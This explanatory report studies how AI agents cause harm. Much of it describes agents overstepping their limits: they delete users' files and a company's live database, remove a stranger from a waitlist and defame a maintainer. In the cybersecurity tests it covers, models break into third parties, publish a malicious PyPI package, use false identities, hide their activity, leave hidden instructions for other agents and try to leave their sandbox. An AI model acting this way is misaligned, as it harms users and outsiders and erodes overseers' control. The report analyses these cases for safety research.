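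Choosing tasks by their results can also inflate a rate through luck, since some tasks are included only because an agent happened to make a mistake. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this by reporting rates for models they had not used to choose the tasks. The tasks were still much more dangerous than average, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cause side effects in ordinary work.

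### What each kind of rate can show

Provoked tests are most useful for finding out how agents fail and for checking whether a fix worked. If one in 1,600 ordinary tasks leads to a serious failure, a developer would need to run about 160,000 tasks to study 100 such failures. VeriHarm-Bench would supply about 100 examples of damage, though often milder ones, from fewer than 200 tasks. Provoked tests also help a customer choose between models that complete about the same number of tasks, as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did in SABench.

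But a model may improve much more on tests designed to provoke side effects than in ordinary work. Astra's rate of unwanted outcomes in the office tests was less than a fifth of Sol's, and its rate was zero in a separate test of whether a model stays within scope. In simulated coding work, though, its rate of severity 3 flags was nearly half of Sol's. This may be because training helps most when the danger is easy to recognise, but the tests also cover different kinds of work.

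Provoked tests can also give different results about which model is safer. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving users' data alone, but in VeriHarm-Bench it did about as well as GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the older model. A developer who relied only on VeriHarm-Bench could easily have missed the increase in serious overreach that OpenAI found in its employees' sessions.

The rate in ordinary work is the right starting point for predicting total harm, because it can serve as $p$ in the formula for expected harm. If Astra handled a million tasks a day like those in the simulation, it would receive about 630 severity 3 flags daily. The harm would depend on what was at stake in each case, which the severity scale doesn't measure in money or lost work.

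Ordinary rates also apply only to the kind of work they come from. OpenAI's employees probably know more than most people about what an agent might do wrong, and their programming projects usually have version control. OpenAI treats the results mainly as a signal about risk inside the company. The results are weak evidence of how often the same model would email the wrong customer when working for a sales team.

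## What harm have agents done in ordinary use, and who bears it?

Most published incidents harmed the person who gave the agent its task. These users lose files or a few days' work, and some post about it straight away. Agents have also damaged companies' systems, which affects the customers who depend on them, and have occasionally harmed people unconnected to the task. Harm to this last group is probably the most under-reported, because they may never learn that an agent was responsible.

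### Files that users lost

According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer wrote on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer, whom the agent called Craig, was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. He had asked the agent to copy the files that needed work, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone, according to *«Я щось зламав»* from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The first ten of the eleven repair jobs went well.

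The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror". It contained 614 junctions that pointed to Craig's working files. A junction is a Windows folder that holds no files of its own but points to a folder elsewhere on the computer. While clearing out the mirror, the agent mistook the junctions for ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, although the job required deleting only about 7,300. It deleted more than 500 files a second, so someone who noticed the mistake after ten seconds would already have lost about 5,000.

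The agent immediately told Craig that it had broken something, but it had also damaged Git, his version control software. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents needed to restore the files were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. People on Reddit suggested file recovery software, and many criticised Craig for not keeping a copy on a remote server.

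Three developers reported similar losses with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, collected their accounts:

- Joey Kudish said that the agent finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he hadn't requested. It gave a wrong or incomplete folder path to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the work, and the subagent started deleting files from his home folder. He recovered them from backups.
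- Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. The agent had run a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the bin. Shumer had switched on full-access mode, which let it work directly on his computer. OpenAI's president later offered him help.
- Bruno Lemos said that the agent damaged a live database. His screenshot shows the agent admitting that it had mistakenly run destructive tests, which emptied the tables.

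Nobody has confirmed that these three cases share a common fault. The cases are plausible, though, because OpenAI's tests had already found Sol slightly worse than its predecessor at leaving users' data alone. Lemos's case also shows that approving "run the tests" can be dangerous.

Other users have lost even more data while taking precautions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another case, in which the developer was testing protections against this kind of loss.

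*AI agents behaving badly* (2026), published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes two more cases. A photographer in Greece asked Google's Antigravity to help sort his files, and it reportedly deleted the entire contents of a hard drive. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her emails anyway, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. Yue had tested the agent on a dummy inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she believes the agent lost her instruction while working through it.

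Yue called this a "rookie mistake", and the photographer accepted part of the blame. Users have some control over these losses, since they choose what the agent can access and whether to keep a backup. But this is only a partial defence of the products, because most users can't be expected to know what a junction does.

### Companies and their customers

When an agent works on a company's live systems, the company's customers share the risk. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, gave a routine task to Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, whose account is reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

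HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its volume-level backups within nine seconds, using a single call to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. According to ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could not stop the deletion.

PocketOS was down for 30 hours over a weekend. The rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings, and Crane wrote that the last three months of reservations were gone. The company recovered its data two days later, so the lasting harm was probably staff time and whatever business its customers lost that weekend. Someone who had never heard of PocketOS or Cursor may have come to collect a car and found no record of the booking.

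A well-known earlier case involved Replit, whose agent builds and runs applications for people who may not be able to program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application. He wrote on X that he had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It told him he could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked.

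Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, apologised, and announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. His confirmation makes the case better documented than most. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false claim that the data was gone, it could have harmed him more than the deletion did.

Companies don't always accept that an agent was to blame. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour disruption to a system for tracking cloud costs the previous December, after an engineer let it try to fix a problem by itself. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that any tool or manual action could have led to the same result. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can do this sort of damage only if it has excessive permissions.

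In one prominent case, the AI agent blamed for a loss may have had no part in it. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) repeated a claim by the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet about *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series due to start on 22 November. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, gave an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the whole edited season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and moved the premiere to 2027. TV4's programme director then blamed human error and a failed backup.

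Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found no AI involvement. The production team still had the raw footage, so it could edit the season again. TV4 is not a neutral judge of its own supplier, but its investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources. So the case shouldn't count as harm by an agent unless new evidence emerges.

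### People outside the task

An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he later asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that the system let customers cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list.

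Losing a place on a waitlist is a small harm, but it differs from the earlier cases because the user gained from it. Craig had every reason to complain, whereas a user who gets the class he wanted has much less reason to check how the agent got it. The stranger probably just saw that the place was gone, and had no way to limit the agent's permissions or otherwise reduce the risk.

In February 2026, an agent harmed the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps decide which changes to accept into Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a change, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

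Shambaugh described the incident on his own blog. To attack him, the agent needed only an account for submitting code and a website where it could publish without anyone's review. It later posted an apology, but people had already read the attack. Its operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said they had not told the agent to attack him or read the post before it was published. If that is true, the operator had asked only for contributions to scientific software, and the attack was a side effect. But an anonymous claim is hard to check, and someone who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it.

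In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied such harms more closely by giving six OpenClaw agents real email accounts and chat access for two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with unrestricted use of the command line and in some cases administrator rights. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and often tried to make them misbehave. The study therefore shows what agents can do under such pressure, but does not estimate how often they fail.

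The incident closest to ordinary use happened without trickery. An agent called Ash wrote an account of its first week of emailing people and posted it in the lab's chat and on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The post named six researchers without their consent. When one objected, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher deliberately kept pressing, and Ash made larger and larger concessions. It deleted its records of all the researchers, agreed to leave the chat server, and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

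Most of the other incidents began with a request from someone who did not own the agent:

- *Disclosure.* A researcher told Ash that he urgently needed a list of recent emails. It gave him details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but it disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email. The researchers had planted these details.
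- *Damage to the owner's tools.* A researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole local mail setup. The owner had to reinstall the software by hand, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.
- *Endless work.* A researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. This probably cost less than a dollar, but one agent also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely.
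- *A false alarm.* After the two weeks had ended, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it that a certain person, whom the researcher had made up, was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about it.

The false alarm was misuse, because the person giving the instructions wanted the message to spread. But if the accused third party had been real, the agent would have needed only an email account and a contact list to harm them.

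Shapira and colleagues ask whether the person who requested the information or whoever built the agent without adequate protections is responsible when an agent discloses private information, but they leave the question open. In practice, the person harmed bears the loss at first. A third party who is harmed can shift that loss to someone else only after finding out that an agent caused it and who was running the agent.

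### Where a task ends

Whether someone counts as a third party depends on the task's bounded domain, meaning the systems, data and people the task is supposed to affect. This domain has three limits: what the task is about, what the software permits, and what the law or the owner authorises. Suppose a sales assistant asks an agent to update the prices in a spreadsheet on the company's shared drive. The task is about one column, the software may permit changes to every file on the drive, and the company has authorised the sales assistant to edit the sales department's files but not the payroll.

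If $T$, $P$ and $A$ are the sets of changes that fall within these three limits, the bounded domain covers the changes that fall within all of them:

$$D = T \cap P \cap A$$

The limits often disagree, as some of the incidents show:

| Action | Within the task? | Permitted by the software? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting 7,300 old files from Craig's mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting 48,218 of his working files | No | Yes | No |
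| Deleting PocketOS's live database | No | Yes | No |
| Taking a stranger off the waitlist | Arguably | Yes, because of a flaw | No |
| Publishing the attack on Shambaugh | No | Yes | Unclear |

(The last entry is unclear because people may criticise a maintainer without his permission, but defamation is unlawful.)

Every entry in the third column is "yes" because an agent cannot complete an action that the software does not permit. The other two limits work only if the agent recognises and follows them. An agent's direct mistakes can therefore affect anything in $P$ that lies outside $T \cap A$. If a task concerns 40 files and the agent's account can change 200,000, the other 199,960 are exposed. The 40 files are also at risk, since an agent can do authorised work badly.

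The waitlist case is harder to classify than the deletions because the user did ask to move up. A person could reasonably take that as a request to use any option the gym offers its customers. But the user had no right to cancel a stranger's reservation, so he couldn't give that right to his agent.

### How effects get out

Permissions limit only what an agent changes directly. Its effects can then travel further, even to systems that the agent can't access.

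The simplest way for an agent to harm people other than its user is through a shared system. If several people use one disk, server or database, an agent that fills it, slows it down or deletes from it affects them all. Small systems are easy to overload. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each stopped an agent's email server from working.

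Credentials connect systems that appear separate. PocketOS's agent was doing a programming task, but a credential let it delete storage at another company, including the rental businesses' bookings. Copying a credential, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its user's access tokens, can also cause harm much later.

Published code spreads because programs download other people's code automatically. In 2016, a programmer removed a module called left-pad from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. Its 11 lines added spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, directly or through other modules, and could not be built without it. npm restored it within hours. The programmer removed left-pad on purpose, but an agent with permission to publish could cause the same disruption by removing a module that looked unused, because the agent might have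 no way of seeing from inside the project who depended on the module.

Messages and payments are meant to cross the boundary. Ash's email software was working correctly when it sent the false accusation. When an agent orders parts by mistake, the supplier may buy materials and turn away other customers before anyone cancels. The buyer then gets the money back only if the supplier agrees. Anthropic found customers' agents autonomously placing cryptocurrency trades, though it couldn't tell whether any were real.

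Finally, people act on false information. An agent that wrongly reports success can make its user stop looking for a problem, as could have happened when Ash said that it had deleted the email. Errors also spread among people and programs that never dealt with the original agent. After Ash posted about the incident, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password, which Ash hadn't done. In Shambaugh's case, which involved false claims by an agent, the news site Ars Technica had to retract an article about the attack because it contained quotations from him that an AI tool had invented.

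These routes often combine. For example, an agent might use a credential to change a price in a shared database. The shop's website would then show the wrong price, customers would place orders, and a supplier would ship the goods. Restoring the database would correct the price but not cancel the orders.

### How reliable is the record?

Many of these cases rest on one person's account. Craig's Reddit post is no longer available, apparently because moderators or the site objected to a photograph of a screen, and the fitness class story comes from the user. The accounts may still be true, since developers have little to gain from describing a loss that makes them look careless, although a dramatic story attracts attention.

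Several articles about a case can also rest on the same source, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. InternetUA and SC Media UK both drew on TechRadar's coverage of Craig's post, so if Craig was wrong about something, all three probably repeat the error. Articles can also introduce errors. The subtitle of Mallett's article says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anysphere develops it and Anthropic supplied only the model.

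Agents' own explanations are also weak evidence. PocketOS's agent wrote a "confession" that listed the rules it had broken. A language model can produce a convincing explanation of a past action from the visible record, whether or not that explanation describes what caused the action. The confession helps investigators find out which call the agent made, which they can check against logs, but it is much less useful for finding out why the agent made it.

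The best-supported cases have a second source with access to the systems, or an admission against the source's own interest. Replit confirmed the deletion by its agent, and OpenAI published cases of overreach by its own model. Shapira and colleagues released the full chat logs from their study. By contrast, Amazon and TV4 had reasons to play down the role of AI, and the people who first reported those cases may have had reasons to emphasise it.

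Totals are even harder to interpret. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products that protect companies from this kind of damage, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Even if all 188 cases are genuine, we can't tell from the count how risky agents are, because nobody knows how many runs produced them. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million runs and one in 5.3 million if there were a billion.

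Reporting matters as much as the number of runs. A rough estimate of the true rate would be

$$r = \frac{C \times g}{q \times N}$$

where $C$ is the number of cases in the tally, $g$ is the share that are genuine, $q$ is the share of real cases that reach the tally, and $N$ is the number of runs. Suppose there were a billion runs, 90% of the 188 cases are genuine, and one real case in 100 gets reported. The true number of cases would then be about 17,000, or one in 59,000 runs. This is 90 times the rate that the raw count implies, and the figures for $g$, $q$ and $N$ are all guesses.

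$q$ also differs between kinds of harm. A wiped hard drive is obvious within minutes, and a funny apology from the agent makes the story spread further. People are less likely to notice a missing comment, a leaked email or a lost place on a waitlist, and companies may prefer not to publicise their mistakes. Deleted files therefore probably make up a larger share of recorded harm than of actual harm, while disclosure and harm to third parties are probably underrepresented.

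Incident reports are useful mainly for showing that a certain kind of harm can happen and how. They can't show how often it happens, because successful runs almost never appear in them. Craig's first ten jobs are known only because the eleventh went wrong, so one in eleven isn't a reliable estimate of his agent's failure rate. A growing number of reports doesn't show that agents are getting worse, since many more people now use them. The reports also can't show that one product is safer than another, because the more popular product will usually have more incidents.

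### How often can't an action be undone?

Anthropic's study of agents in use avoids some of these problems because it started from a random sample of tool calls, not from complaints. The sample contained 998,481 calls that customers' agents made between late 2025 and early 2026. An estimated 0.8% of them were irreversible, but an irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, and most of those emails were presumably what the company wanted to send. If one in 1,000 irreversible calls were a mistake, a million calls would include about eight irreversible mistakes.

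A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. An agent that makes 50 calls in a task would make 0.4 irreversible calls on average. If irreversible calls were spread at random, about a third of such tasks would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so the share of tasks affected is likely to be lower. Each affected task would then contain several irreversible calls.

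The sample consists of individual calls, so agents that make many calls count for more. A programming agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job. An agent that answers customers may make only three calls, to look up an order, write a reply and send it, and the last of these is irreversible. The 0.8% figure is therefore a poor guide for a company that wants an agent to handle its correspondence.

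Whether an action is reversible also depends on facts that the model classifying the calls may not have seen, such as whether a backup exists. PocketOS recovered data that had seemed permanently lost, while Craig lost his history even though he had version control. Each call also counts equally toward the share, whether it deletes one temporary file or wipes a home folder.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. The estimate that people were involved in 73% of calls is probably too high, because Anthropic's manual check found that its classifier sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved. The classifier was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement. At least a quarter of the calls therefore seem to have had nobody overseeing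 them, although some customers may have reviewed the results later in ways that Anthropic couldn't see.

The figures also cover only one company's models, and the sample ended before the 2026 incidents that Craig, Crane and the GPT-5.6 Sol users reported. Software engineering work, the largest use in the sample, is relatively easy to test and review. As more people use agents for sales, recruitment and legal work, which involve more messages to outsiders, the share of irreversible actions may well rise.

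## What have agents done when tests gave them the live internet?

To measure how well a model can hack, testers often give it a capture-the-flag exercise. They describe a fictional company, hide some secret text (the "flag") on one of its machines, and ask the agent to break in and find it. The agent is supposed to reach only machines built for the exercise. In two sets of these tests, some agents reached the real internet and attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the exercise. The internet access was a mistake in Anthropic's tests but deliberate in those of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

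The testers had asked for an attack and switched off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with one. But nobody had asked for an attack on outsiders, so the harm to them was a side effect. Because the investigators had complete records and could run the models again, we can learn more about why the agents overstepped from these cases than from a user's post about lost files.

### Four Claude incidents

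In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The search had missed some records, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

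An outside firm, Irregular, built all four exercises. Anthropic told the agents in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

The earliest incident, in January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally cut off its target, which made the exercise impossible, and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried seven more times. Meanwhile, it found a third party's machine and mistook it for part of the exercise. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials, weakened the machine's security settings and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it used up its token budget.

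Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company's website. It wrote in its chain of thought that the site was real and that its 433 users were real people. It downloaded their data anyway, deleted an account, and stopped when the site no longer responded. It had assumed that anything it could reach from the exercise's network was part of the exercise.

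An unreleased research model lost its target partway through, because the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets, assumed the machines it found were other contestants' targets, and broke into one company's system. When it later recognised the company's name, it declared the company out of scope and ended the attack. It was the only one of the four models that stopped because it realised its target was real.

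Claude Mythos 5 took the most elaborate steps. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, because it expected the fictional company to install the package. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and thought it needed a phone number to get the address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. Eventually it found a free email service and published the package. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One firm's system leaked a credential, which the agent used to enter the firm's live database. The session ran out of time while the agent was preparing another package.

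Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, and never seriously reconsidered.

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not searched its records, perhaps nobody would have connected these break-ins with an AI agent.

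### Changing the evidence and running the models again

A chain of thought may not reflect what produced an action, so in a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic (2026) tested the models' explanations by resampling. The researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, edited what the agent had just seen, and let the same model continue many times. When the agent took several more steps, another model simulated its tools. A grading model then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

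If an agent attacked only because it thought the target was fake, evidence that the target was real should have stopped it. The results were quite different for the three models that Anthropic tested this way:

| Model | Change to the record | Went ahead without the change | Went ahead with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the network is real | About 45% | About 45% |
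| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the site that access is not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's turn forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | A made-up name in place of the real company's | 94.5% | 100% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company is real | 94.5% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already took the company to be real, so more proof of that made no difference. It did respond to signs that it lacked permission, and in most of the 23% of reruns where it continued despite the notice, it only read pages or data. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised to enter the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had authorised it, it said every time that its actions were not permitted. So the model could work out the right answer, but it raised the question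 unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

The research model's decision to stop looks like luck. When the researchers reran it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they added an instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The unfinished Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit before it did any harm. A working way to quit might have prevented both incidents.

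Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to excuse. With the added signs, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead just as often. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

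The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the agent's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. A limit stated at the start of a long job may therefore protect users less than they expect. The test doesn't show this directly, because the researchers inserted the reminder when the agent was already misbehaving. On the small coding tasks that Qu and colleagues used, stated limits worked very well.

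All these reruns kept the agent's earlier actions in the record, so some of the harm may have come from the model continuing what it seemed to have started. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between edited and unedited versions than in any single percentage.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic concluded that the models had two faults: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what they are doing, and recklessness, which means continuing to try to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

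The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. The researchers showed each tool result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described new evidence that way only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It usually treated the evidence as part of the simulation. For example, when security firms' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

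This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question and had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access. A person who had been told that would also doubt what they saw.

But the model's answers changed during the run even though the prompt stayed the same. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. By the time it published, it almost never did. It was also twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) if the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read, so its statements about where it was evidently depended on something besides the evidence.

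Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It also used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words, and found weak hints of doubts that the model had not written down. This is weak evidence because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

An agent can act recklessly without being mistaken about its environment. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was handling real people's data and continued without checking whether it had permission.

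In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been told they were offline and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It was also reassured that its most recent model had stopped by itself. By September it had withdrawn the argument about what the models believed, saying it should not have relied on Claude's own account of its beliefs. The reruns had also given it less reason to be reassured by the most recent model.

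The company also changed its ranking of the incidents. In July it considered the Opus 4.7 break-ins the most serious because of the data they exposed, but in September it was most worried about Mythos 5 because of what the model might do elsewhere. These judgements can both be right, since the first was about damage already done.

Anthropic still describes the misalignment as narrow. The agents pursued only the flag, worked alone and did not try to hide their actions. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before.

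Anthropic didn't find a single cause, but it now regrets one training decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and one version's training included tasks with a genuine obstacle, where the model earned its reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. There was weak evidence that these tasks made models lazy, and employees found the other version more usable. Anthropic released that other version, whose training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 a broader set of the obstacle tasks. The copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

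So an agent's willingness to stop depends partly on training, and developers can give up some of it for convenience and may not notice the loss for months. In this case, the two versions had looked similar in Anthropic's alignment tests.

### Replicating the behaviour in simulations

Anthropic built simulated scenarios to find out how newer models would behave, and ran eight models in them. One was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Another set gave the agent ordinary software and data work that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

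| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. This looks more like Mythos 5 being unusually bad than like models steadily improving. In the other work, the newest models did better than all the earlier ones.

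As with other provoked tests, the absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, especially as the program that ran the scenarios was trying to draw out bad behaviour. In every severely harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it judged the computers to be real but the people to be bots or actors.

These models may do harm only when they think nobody can get hurt, but an agent that behaves this way is safe only if it can tell a simulation from reality, and the incidents show that it sometimes can't. Anthropic suggests that training may make models more likely to guess wrong. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may tend to assume that it is in one.

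### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts at two simulated networks. The 19 unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier, 17 of them by Mythos 5, came from 10 of those attempts.

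Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort. Mythos 5 found an open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise, and submitted a change containing malicious code. It invented people to vouch for the change and messaged the project's maintainers under false names. It also left hidden instructions for other people's coding agents. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old who was not involved in the test, warned a maintainer about the malware. The agent then used a second account to discredit him and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

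The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But the institute said that several cases came close to causing harm, and that people's vigilance had prevented it, not a technical barrier. Extracts from AISI's technical report in a post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) show that the agent did briefly have access to an isolated environment where a suspicious member of the public had run the code.

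This case differed from Anthropic's four in two ways. The agent tried to hide what it had done, which Anthropic had not seen in its own incidents. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these instructions and followed them.

Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in one of 35 attempts. Such a large gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the attempts had been independent, but an agent that finds another agent's fake accounts can misbehave more easily. The count of 19 actions is an even poorer basis for comparing models, because one agent took most of them.

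The instructions asked the agents to solve the challenge but did not specifically forbid using the open internet against outsiders or deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such prohibitions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. The prompt errors mentioned earlier also made the challenge look unsolvable within the intended scope, but only in some of the attempts where agents overstepped.

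This is another case of underspecification, with much higher stakes than a request to tidy a folder. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who calls this "genie-like behavior" because the agent does what was asked in a way nobody expected.

AISI later examined the model's reasoning in simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in other companies'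 models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, given how easily Mythos 5 concluded it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. The recommendation risks penalising models that correctly recognise a game, so it helps to check whether the model had good reasons for its belief.

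OpenAI's models have not clearly improved in this respect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. But in OpenAI's simulations of ordinary coding work, Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol. A model can apparently become more careful at everyday work while becoming less careful when its task is to attack something.

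### Failed containment or failed alignment?

Willison blames the set-up. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open connection and no filters had attacked real targets. Anthropic also believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended. This is a strong argument, because inside a sealed network many of the same actions would have been what the testers had asked for.

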